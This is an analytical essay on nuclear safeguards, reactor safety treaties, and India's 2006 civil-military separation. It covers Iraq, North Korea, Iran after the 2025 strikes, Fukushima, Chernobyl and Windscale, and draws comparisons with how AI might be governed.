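Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that a sharp distinction between civilian and military programmes makes it much easier to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that AI has no equivalent. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, and nobody needs to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. The United States relies on this in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which buy fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. An AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

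They are right about a country that only buys reactor fuel and later sends it away, but wrong to describe enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing as unique to bomb-making, with "no peaceful purpose". France reprocesses spent fuel to make new fuel for power stations, and civilian research reactors have used bomb-grade uranium for decades. The IAEA has had inspection rules specifically for civilian reprocessing plants since the 1960s.

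Enrichment is an even harder case, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To make 4.5% fuel, the strength that Iran's Bushehr power station uses, a plant removes other atoms until about 156 of the 1,000 remain. At 60%, about 12 remain, and at the 90% typical of weapons, about eight. By a standard formula for enrichment effort, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, making 4.5% fuel takes about 65% of the effort needed to reach 90%, and making 60% material takes about 97%.

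The same machinery can enrich uranium for civilian or military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 20% as the boundary between low and high enrichment because a bomb made from uranium below that level would be impractically large, but the uranium's properties don't change abruptly at 20%. Governments chose the boundary, and inspectors maintain it by measuring enrichment levels.

Nuclear safeguards rely on several physical facts. Nobody can copy plutonium, so taking 8 kg from a store leaves it 8 kg short. Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation that identifies them, so instruments can check what is inside a closed container. A laboratory can tell from a speck of dust how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. Bomb material comes from a few kinds of plant that are expensive to build, and power-station fuel needs further work in one of them before it can be used in a bomb, so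 other governments have some time to react.

The sharp line therefore exists partly because of the safeguards meant to enforce it. Klyman and Piliero are closer to the truth about AI. A company can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so nuclear-style material accounting would show nothing missing. Even for AI, though, "none" is too strong for the physical equipment. As they note, advanced models depend on a finite supply of specialised chips, which someone could at least count.

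### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter during their earlier routine visits to the site.

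One of Iraq's enrichment methods used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then abandoned it as inefficient and published much of the technology. Foreign analysts missed Iraq's use of it, which they assumed nobody would bother with, although the consultants of 1946 had worried mainly about inspectors missing methods too new for them to have heard of.

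Inspectors compared Iraq's declarations with the material at the declared sites, and the two agreed, so the accounting had not technically failed. But this check only showed whether the declarations were correct, and the danger was that the declarations were incomplete.

In North Korea, inspectors detected a false declaration early enough for other governments to act, but those governments did not prevent the country from building a bomb. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in 1993. North Korea refused, and the agency's Board reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and North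 Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that countries can choose to sign. It widens the declaration to include research that doesn't involve nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and uranium mines, which INFCIRC/153 had exempted from inspection. Inspectors may also visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency can therefore look for signs of a hidden programme across a whole country.

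The Protocol makes a secret plant harder to run but cannot rule one out, and the countries most likely to build one have the least reason to sign. It also brings inspection closer to what the consultants of 1946 disliked, because it lets outsiders ask about research and manufacturing that a country may be doing for ordinary reasons.

### Submarines and the five nuclear-weapon states

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a country take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than weapons, the main example being submarine reactors. The country must promise not to make nuclear explosives with the material and must tell the agency the quantity and composition of what is unsafeguarded. But the agency has no say over the military activity and no right to classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

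Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, traces the provision to Italy and Germany, which wanted room for military nuclear activities other than weapons. No country without nuclear weapons has used it for a submarine, but *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) describes two that intend to. Australia plans to acquire submarines fuelled with weapon-grade uranium, which the United States or Britain would seal into the reactors for about 33 years. Brazil is developing its own submarines and reportedly plans to use uranium enriched to below 20%, but they would need refuelling at least three times. Both countries were still negotiating arrangements with the IAEA in November 2025.

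Rauf calls the provision a loophole and warns that these arrangements will set a precedent for countries such as Japan and South Korea. He proposes verifying the fuel before it goes into the submarine, checking in port that nobody has opened the reactor, and measuring the spent fuel at the end. Australia may be the less worrying case in practice, because a welded reactor that nobody needs to open for 33 years seems a poor source of secret bomb material. Brazil would have to replace the fuel several times, which would give inspectors more opportunities to check it but also more fuel to check.

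The exemption also shows that the NPT separates nuclear explosives from all other uses, including military ones. Inspectors can no longer monitor material once it goes to a permitted military use.

Safeguards cover even less in the five nuclear-weapon states. These states have voluntarily offered some civilian facilities for inspection, and the agency chooses which of these to inspect. The agency's conclusion for the five, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, covers only material in "selected facilities" and allows for material that a government has legally withdrawn. The five states may run civilian and military programmes side by side, and no outside body verifies the boundary between them. They include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

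### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran is the system's most serious current failure. It has been a member of the NPT throughout, has a standard safeguards agreement, and denies wanting a bomb. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety.

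The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that when the attack began, Iran's stock of enriched uranium included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has ever produced uranium enriched to that level. At 60%, this material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency cannot say how much of the uranium still exists or where it is. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex near Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. According to a news report carried by ThePrint, the agency and Western powers believe that most of the stock is intact.

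Diplomacy has so far failed to get the inspectors back in. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Later that month, UN sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force at the request of France, Germany and Britain, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* recounts. Iran declared the procedures void in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

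The IAEA Board's process has also been slow. On 10 June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to repeat that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. A year after the finding of non-compliance, the Board had still not decided when to send the formal report on it to the Security Council.

By November 2026, the situation had hardly changed. Inspectors had not seen Iran's 60% enriched uranium for 17 months, although the agency's guidelines say they should check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power station. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so a clean result there gives almost no information about the 60% uranium.

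Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing started. The agency admitted that it "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

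Iran responds that nobody can expect normal inspections in a country under threat of attack. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. The argument has some merit, because the attacks did end the inspections, and a government may reasonably worry that telling inspectors where its uranium is will help someone bomb it. Iran has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

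But the attacks don't explain the failures that the Board had identified before the bombing began. They also don't fully explain why, in the months before its June 2026 report, the agency got no access to about a dozen declared sites that the 2025 strikes did not hit. Iran maintains that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow. Meanwhile, some members of its parliament want to go further, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that they were debating whether to leave the treaty.

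If inspectors return, they will have to work through rubble to draw up a material balance. Before the war they measured 432.9 kg of the 60% uranium and estimated the remaining 8 kg from operating records, so they have a good starting figure, but they may now find less. Some of the missing uranium could be in collapsed tunnels and some in a secret plant, and the material balance equation would not distinguish between the two.

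## Reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and the safety treaties

Japan had one of the best safeguards records in the world when three of its reactors melted down in March 2011. IAEA inspectors had been checking all its nuclear material since the late 1970s, and in 1999 it became the first country with power reactors to adopt the Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) reports that every year since 2003, the IAEA had found that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. By January 2011, the agency had extended "integrated safeguards", a streamlined form of inspection for countries with that finding, to every nuclear site in Japan. The meltdowns show that keeping a technology civilian is not enough to make it safe.

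### What the inspectors knew about Fukushima

In July 2010 Japan's science ministry, MEXT, reported the IAEA's latest finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The Fukushima accident did not change this finding. At the end of 2011 the IAEA still listed Japan among the 51 countries under integrated safeguards, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority describes an uninterrupted series of favourable findings that includes the year of the accident. The findings were correct, because the inspectors' job was to check whether anyone had diverted nuclear material, and nobody had done so.

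The accident disrupted the inspectors' work. The blackout stopped the surveillance cameras at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and inspectors could not enter the site until October. Some seals had held, but in one storage building alone they had to recheck 6,375 fuel assemblies. They could not reach the melted fuel in Units 1 to 3. The Authority considers it practically impossible for anyone to remove that fuel, so the dangerous radiation in the reactors also protects it from diversion.

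After the accident, safeguards staff studied satellite images of the plant every day and analysed which radioactive substances it held, which helped the IAEA to inform governments and the public. But they had no authority over the plant's sea defences or backup generators.

### How the plant failed

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, and the three reactors that were running shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep water moving through it. Emergency diesel generators ran the pumps until a tsunami caused by the earthquake disabled every generator except one at Unit 6. Without cooling, the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The overheated metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

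The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) puts much of the blame on a widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". The plant's operators accepted this belief, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Planners assumed that a plant would never lose all its power for long and did not consider that several reactors might fail at once. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, which ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site, which had defences against one of 5.7 metres. Managers asked for more study instead of building higher defences.

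A Japanese parliamentary inquiry was harsher, calling the Fukushima accident "profoundly man-made" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and the industry. This account comes from *Japanese Diet Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission official report published*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, by the IAEA's count. The Japan Times (2015) puts the number at more than 160,000, which may include people who left without an official order. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that, a decade later, a UN scientific committee had found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. The disruption was deadlier than the radiation. Local authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to after-effects of the disaster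 such as stress and interrupted medical care, although some of those people had fled the tsunami rather than the plant.

### Chernobyl and its military ancestors

Chernobyl is a weaker test of safeguards because the Soviet Union, as a nuclear-weapon state, did not have to open its power stations to inspectors. But it shows how far the harm from a civilian accident can spread, and its civilian reactor was developed from military designs.

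Soviet engineers developed Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, from the reactors that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Both types use graphite blocks to slow neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. If it boils away, more neutrons are free to split uranium, so the reactor gets hotter and boils more water. In most other power reactors, water slows the neutrons, so losing it tends to stop the chain reaction.

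On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had disabled several safety systems and were running the reactor at low power, where it was unstable, with most control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods moved into the core, but their graphite sections pushed out water and briefly strengthened the reaction. The power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. The fire lasted about ten days.

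Two workers died that night, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in 1986 and moved more than 200,000 others later. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers. Contaminated milk probably caused many of these cases. A group of UN agencies estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, though such estimates are very uncertain.

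The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl accident for almost three days. Workers at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away, found radioactive contamination on 28 April and at first suspected their own plant. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Because of the fallout, some hill farmers in Britain faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012.

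The RBMK's military ancestry doesn't prove that reactors with military origins are unsafe. The most common civilian type, the pressurised water reactor, descends from the reactors in American submarines. Secrecy was probably a bigger problem. The ministry that built Soviet bombs also oversaw the RBMK's design and ran the Leningrad power station, where an accident in 1975 had revealed some of the same weaknesses. Chernobyl belonged to a civilian energy ministry, and its operators never received a full account of the Leningrad accident. This is some evidence that dividing military from civilian organisations can make civilian technology more dangerous. However, such a secretive ministry might have withheld the information from its own operators too.

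### The treaties of 1986

Governments adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, requires a country to warn others promptly if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Its list of facilities starts with "any nuclear reactor wherever located" (Centre for International Law, 1986), so it covers military reactors as well as civilian ones. The treaty took effect on 27 October 1986, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties.

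The treaty still depends on a government admitting that it has had an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and many suspected Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex that once made plutonium for bombs. Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the treaty may not have required a warning, but nobody could send inspectors to Mayak to find out what had happened.

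Under the second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a country may ask the others for experts or equipment, and they must decide promptly whether they can provide them. Neither treaty sets standards for building or running a reactor.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The first treaty on preventing reactor accidents came eight years after Chernobyl. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers only "land-based civil" nuclear power plants and the storage and waste facilities on the same site. It leaves out research reactors, fuel factories, reprocessing plants, ships and everything military. Its preamble describes it as an "incentive" convention that commits countries to general principles, not detailed standards, and says each country is responsible for the safety of its own plants.

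Most of the duties are to take "appropriate steps". A country must have a regulator with enough money and authority, license its plants, assess their safety throughout their lives and rehearse emergency plans. If a plant is below standard, the government must make all "reasonably practicable" improvements or plan to close it, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when deciding how soon to close it.

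The main check is peer review by other governments. At least once every three years, each country reports on how it is meeting its obligations, and the others can question it at a meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the public gets a summary that every country has to approve. The IAEA organises the meetings and passes on the documents, but it has no right under the convention to inspect plants. If governments disagree about what the convention requires, they consult one another at a meeting.

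Japan had belonged to the convention from the start and had gone through four of these reviews before 2011. One article requires a country to separate its nuclear regulator from any body that promotes nuclear energy. But Japan's main regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The government made the regulator independent only after the accident.

Fukushima is therefore evidence against the safety treaty as well as against relying on safeguards. The treaty had the right rule, but the reviews did not get Japan to follow it. Compulsory inspection might not have been enough either. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007 at the government's invitation. It asked for a clearer division of responsibilities but judged the system favourably overall.

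### The failed amendment of 2015

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention. New plants would have to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid contaminating the surrounding land for years. Existing plants would have to make safety improvements with the same aims, which could be expensive. At a meeting in 2014, two-thirds of the countries voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

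The United States and Russia both resisted the amendment, according to eight diplomats quoted by Swissinfo, even though relations between the two countries were at their worst since the Cold War. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported more reactors. Opponents argued that the amendment would stall in national parliaments, the Japan Times reported. Their concern was reasonable, because three-quarters of the convention's 77 members would have had to ratify the amendment, and it would then have bound only those that had done so. But slow ratification was a poor reason to reject the amendment, since the existing, weaker text would have stayed in force in the meantime.

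The conference instead adopted a political statement, the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015), which keeps the Swiss aims for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and any reasonably practicable improvements. The German Federal Environment Ministry points out that countries are supposed to report on their progress at the review meetings. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, the head of the Swiss regulator called the outcome a success for nuclear safety worldwide. Every country present accepted the aims, but none took on a new legal duty. The European Union had gone further in 2014, when it wrote a similar aim into binding law for its members.

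### Why governments accept inspectors for bombs but not for accidents

The two systems cover many of the same power stations, but safeguards are much stricter.

| | Safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Land-based civil power plants |
| **Who checks** | IAEA inspectors, who visit in person | The country's own regulator, while other governments review its report |
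| **Standard** | Measured quantities of plutonium and uranium | General principles |
| **Response to a breach** | The IAEA's Board can go to the UN Security Council | Governments discuss it at a meeting |

The IAEA carried out 2,024 safeguards inspections in 2011. Its safety experts also visit plants, but only when a government invites them. Iran started up its Bushehr power station in 2011 without having joined the safety convention, although the IAEA was inspecting the station's fuel.

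Secrecy can't be the whole explanation for this difference, because governments already let foreign inspectors into these buildings to count fuel. Who gets hurt probably matters more. A country that secretly builds a bomb threatens its neighbours, so they want proof that it isn't building one. A meltdown damages the country's own land first, so its neighbours may assume that it is already being as careful as it can. But the Chernobyl accident also harmed neighbouring countries, and before the Fukushima accident the Japanese government wasn't careful enough, even though it had every reason to be.

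The strongest countries also wrote the nuclear rules to suit themselves, making safeguards compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. A safety inspectorate that exempted the nuclear-weapon states would miss a large share of the world's power reactors, and would not have covered the one that exploded at Chernobyl. Washington and Moscow spent decades promoting inspections for other countries, yet both resisted a safety amendment that would have applied to their own plants.

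Safety is also harder to measure. Inspectors can check whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but there is no equivalent figure for a safe reactor. An inspector who told Japan to build a higher sea wall would have been making a decision about costs that governments regard as theirs to make, and would have shared the blame if the wall had still been too low.

These obstacles can be overcome. Lithuania had two RBMK reactors, which once supplied most of its electricity. The European Union made closing them a condition of membership, and Lithuania shut one in 2004 and the other in 2009. Governments will apparently give up some control over reactor safety if they get something valuable enough in return, much as countries accepted safeguards partly in exchange for nuclear technology. The 1994 convention offers governments very little in return for accepting inspectors.

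### The military accidents of 1957

The convention covers only civilian power plants, so it also leaves out the kind of site where two of the worst early nuclear accidents happened. On 29 September 1957 the cooling system failed on a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, where the Soviet Union was making plutonium for bombs. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded, contaminating a strip of land about 300 km long. More than 10,000 people eventually had to move. The site was secret and not on maps, so the accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

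Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. Britain had built it in a hurry to make plutonium for its own bombs, and cooled it with air that went out through a chimney. The fire began while operators were heating the graphite to release stored energy. Filters on the chimney, which some engineers had considered unnecessary, caught much of the radioactive dust. The authorities still had to pour away milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report on the causes secret, partly because he feared that publishing it would discourage the United States from sharing nuclear technology with Britain.

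If the accidents at Mayak and Windscale happened today, the Convention on Nuclear Safety would apply to neither, because Mayak's tank and Windscale's reactor were both military and neither was part of a power station. The notification convention would cover both types of facility, but only if the fallout threatened another country. A 1997 treaty on radioactive waste covers military waste only if a government chooses to include it or transfers it permanently to a civilian programme.

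Military programmes may have their own safety rules, and some are strict, but outsiders know less about these rules, and governments can hide the programmes' failures. People living downwind of Windscale or Mayak faced the same kinds of radiation as those near a civilian plant, but the rules that now protect people near civilian plants would not have covered them.

### Attacks on civilian plants

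Safeguards cannot stop an army from attacking a civilian plant. In March 2022 Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, after a battle that set fire to a training building. Its operators shut down the last of the six reactors that September, but the fuel still needs cooling. The plant has repeatedly lost all outside power and relied on diesel generators, including for about a month in autumn 2025. IAEA experts stationed there since September 2022 can report what they see but can't make the soldiers leave.

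The United Arab Emirates has gone unusually far to keep its nuclear programme civilian, giving up both enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States. On 17 May 2026, during the war involving Iran, a drone hit an electrical installation at the country's Barakah nuclear power station, and the plant had to use its backup diesel generators. The IAEA (2026) reported that radiation levels stayed normal and nobody was hurt. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called attacks on nuclear facilities "taboo".

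A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions bans attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release dangerous radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The ban lapses if the plant's electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Separation can therefore help with safety by giving a clearly civilian plant a better legal claim to protection. But a plant that supplies a national grid usually powers military bases as well as homes, so an attacker can easily dispute how civilian it is. The United States has never ratified the 1977 agreement.

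### When rivals share safety technology

Rival governments have sometimes helped each other prevent nuclear accidents without a treaty requiring it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), whose study Hatz summarises, examined American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Ding found that whether these attempts succeeded depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. General information isn't enough to share complex technology, so engineers from both sides have to work closely together, and each side risks exposing sensitive information.

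Permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, show why. A state can tell a rival that such locks exist without revealing much, but helping the rival fit one to a particular warhead requires discussing how that warhead works. Hatz notes that the finding is also relevant to whether rivals could share safety technology for AI.

Civilian reactors are less sensitive than warheads, so cooperation on them should be easier. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives some support for this in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). He recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on civil nuclear safety and security soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. But political rivalry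 can end even fairly uncontroversial work. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Official cooperation on the subject has since broken down, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. NTI and two Chinese organisations held talks at the centre in July 2026 to keep a conversation going between experts.

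## India's 2006 division of its reactors into civilian and military

India never joined the NPT, and for decades it developed power stations and bombs in a single programme. In March 2006 it agreed to divide that programme in two and let inspectors into the civilian part, in return for foreign uranium and reactors. India seems to have kept the agreement, but critics warned from the start that it could do so and still use the deal to make more bombs.

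### Why India agreed

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States responded by cutting off nuclear exports (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2006), and other suppliers gradually did the same.

India carried on largely alone, and by 2005 it was short of uranium. An Indian official told the BBC, "The truth is, we were desperate." Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), four physicists from India and Pakistan, estimated in *Fissile Materials in South Asia* that India needed about 475 tonnes a year from its own mines. Power reactors used 430 tonnes, the two reactors that made plutonium for weapons used 35, and an enrichment plant used the other 10. The mines produced less than 300 tonnes, and India was using up old stocks to cover the difference.

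The American motives were mainly strategic. One official, quoted by the Arms Control Association, said the aim of the wider partnership was "to help India become a major world power in the 21st century". In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal under which India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors, while the United States would change its law and ask other suppliers to relax their rules. Congress changed the law in December 2006, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates its member countries' nuclear export rules, exempted India in September 2008.

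### How India decided what was civilian

*Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, sets out the separation plan. It defines a civilian facility as one that India has determined "not to be relevant to its strategic programme", and calls the choice "solely an Indian determination". The main test was whether inspection would harm national security. A facility that did no weapons work could still be kept off the civilian list if it was on a larger site that mattered to the weapons programme. Supplying electricity to the public did not by itself make a reactor civilian.

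| | Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary power reactors** | 14, with a combined capacity of about 4,400 MW | Eight, with a combined capacity of 2,350 MW: Tarapur 3 and 4, Madras 1 and 2, and Kaiga 1 to 4 |
| **Fast breeder reactors** | None | Both, at Kalpakkam near Madras |
| **Reactors making plutonium for weapons** | None | Dhruva, and CIRUS until it closed in 2010 |
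| **Enrichment plants** | None | All |
| **Reprocessing plants** | One at Tarapur, during some processing runs | The others |

India also declared nine research institutions civilian, including a mathematics institute and a cancer hospital, but described them as irrelevant to safeguards.

Under the plan, inspectors would cover 65% of India's ordinary nuclear power capacity by 2014, up from 19%. That increase overstates the concession, because inspectors already covered four of the plan's 14 civilian reactors, and two large ones that Russia was building would have come under safeguards anyway. Those six alone would have raised the share to about 39%, so the plan added only eight reactors of 220 MW each. Arms Control Today's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* concluded that the plan largely followed the positions India held going into the last days of the talks.

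### What the inspectors may check

India's safeguards agreement, published as the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), took effect in May 2009 with an empty list of facilities. India adds a facility by notifying the IAEA. The agreement also covers imports that India has promised to put under safeguards, and any nuclear material that comes from them or from a listed facility.

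Unlike the NPT, India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA rules out every military use of safeguarded material, including submarine fuel. India can remove a facility from the safeguards list only if the IAEA agrees that the facility is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. The agreement also lets India take "corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop, but it doesn't define these measures.

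Inspectors must not interfere with nuclear work that India carries out independently of the agreement. An enrichment plant that uses only Indian uranium and equipment is legal, unlike Iraq's secret enrichment plant, and inspectors have no reason to look for it. India adopted an Additional Protocol in 2014. Such protocols are usually meant to find hidden weapons programmes, but India's can't serve that purpose because India has its weapons programme openly.

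With the agency's consent, India may also remove material from safeguards if it replaces it with at least as much fissile material of the same element and similar or better quality. Inspectors track an amount of uranium, much as a bank tracks a customer's balance without setting aside particular banknotes.

### The present list

India kept to its deadline. Two reactors at Kakrapar joined the list in 2010, two years early, and the last two of the 14 joined in December 2014. By August 2020 the IAEA's list had 29 facilities, including 20 power reactors, six more than the original 14. It included none of the eight power reactors that India had held back, and no breeder reactors. The IAEA published another addition in January 2023. India now has 24 commercial reactors operating, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank.

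The list has a practical use in trade. BIS, the American export-control office, advises companies to check it regularly for the facilities under safeguards.

### How imported uranium could help make bombs

Mian and colleagues' main objection was that if India bought foreign uranium for its civilian reactors, it could use its own uranium for weapons. The weapons programme would then have more uranium than before, even if India did not cheat and inspectors accounted for every kilogram of the imports.

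They estimated that India's civilian heavy-water reactors would need about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, which without the deal would have had to come from Indian mines. Importing it would free as much uranium as those mines then produced. If a planned new mine also opened, India would have a surplus of 75 to 125 tonnes a year after 2014, even after supplying its military reactors and the power reactors it had kept closed to inspectors.

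India could turn that surplus into bomb material in one of these power reactors. Fuel normally stays in a reactor long enough to build up forms of plutonium that are awkward to use in a bomb. Removing the fuel early yields purer plutonium but uses much more uranium. Running one 220 MW reactor this way would produce 150 to 200 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year and require an extra 190 tonnes of uranium. Reusing some of the uranium in other reactors would reduce the extra amount to about 130 tonnes.

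The surplus would not quite cover even that, so Mian and colleagues assumed India would run the reactor this way only part of the time. That would yield 60 to 100 kg a year, enough for 12 to 20 bombs at 5 kg each. Dhruva, the military reactor that was to stay open, produced only 20 to 25 kg a year. They warned that the refuelling machines might be too slow, since they would have to change fuel much more often than normal.

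Some Indian strategists saw the same opportunity. K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended classifying as many power reactors as possible as civilian, to "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production".

But the plan would also reduce the plutonium that India produced outside safeguards, from about 2,000 kg a year in 2007 to 1,250 kg a year after 2014, as more power reactors came under safeguards. This plutonium is reactor-grade, which is less convenient for weapons but can still be used in them.

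### What the two governments replied

The separation plan records that the Indian and American governments agreed the deal was meant to allow civil nuclear cooperation, and that its purpose "was not to constrain India's strategic programme", meaning its nuclear arsenal. Outlook India printed the Indian government's statement to parliament under the headline *No capping of our strategic programme*.

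The question was more awkward in Washington because the NPT forbids the United States to help a country like India acquire nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service asked whether there were adequate assurances that American cooperation would not assist India's weapons programme. Condoleezza Rice, the Secretary of State, told senators in April 2006 that nothing foreign suppliers provided would add to India's military stockpile. Her statement may be true of the imported uranium, but it doesn't answer an objection about India's own uranium.

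Ashley Tellis, who had helped negotiate the deal as a State Department adviser, gave a better answer in *Atoms for War* (Tellis, 2006), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Tellis calculated that India would need between 20,903 and 30,212 tonnes of uranium to run its two weapons reactors, and to make weapons-grade plutonium in all eight uninspected power reactors, for the rest of their lives. The power reactors alone would produce enough plutonium for more than 2,000 bombs. Mian and colleagues put India's uranium resources at about 95,500 tonnes, roughly three times Tellis's upper estimate. On those numbers, India could build a huge arsenal without importing uranium.

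The shortage in 2006, though, was of mined uranium, and India's reserves could not relieve it until they were mined. Tellis is more convincing about the long run, and Mian and colleagues about the years it would take to open new mines. But even during the shortage, India's two weapons reactors needed only 35 tonnes a year, which the mines could easily supply. A government determined to keep making bombs at the existing rate would have cut electricity production first. The imports therefore mattered mainly if India wanted to make bombs faster, or to avoid choosing between bombs and electricity.

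### What has happened since

India's arsenal has grown steadily, without the surge that some critics predicted. Mian and colleagues put it at perhaps 40 to 50 weapons in 2006. The Federation of American Scientists now estimates about 190, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). The average increase is about seven weapons a year. Critics quoted by Tellis had feared that India's capacity would rise from between six and ten bombs a year to several dozen.

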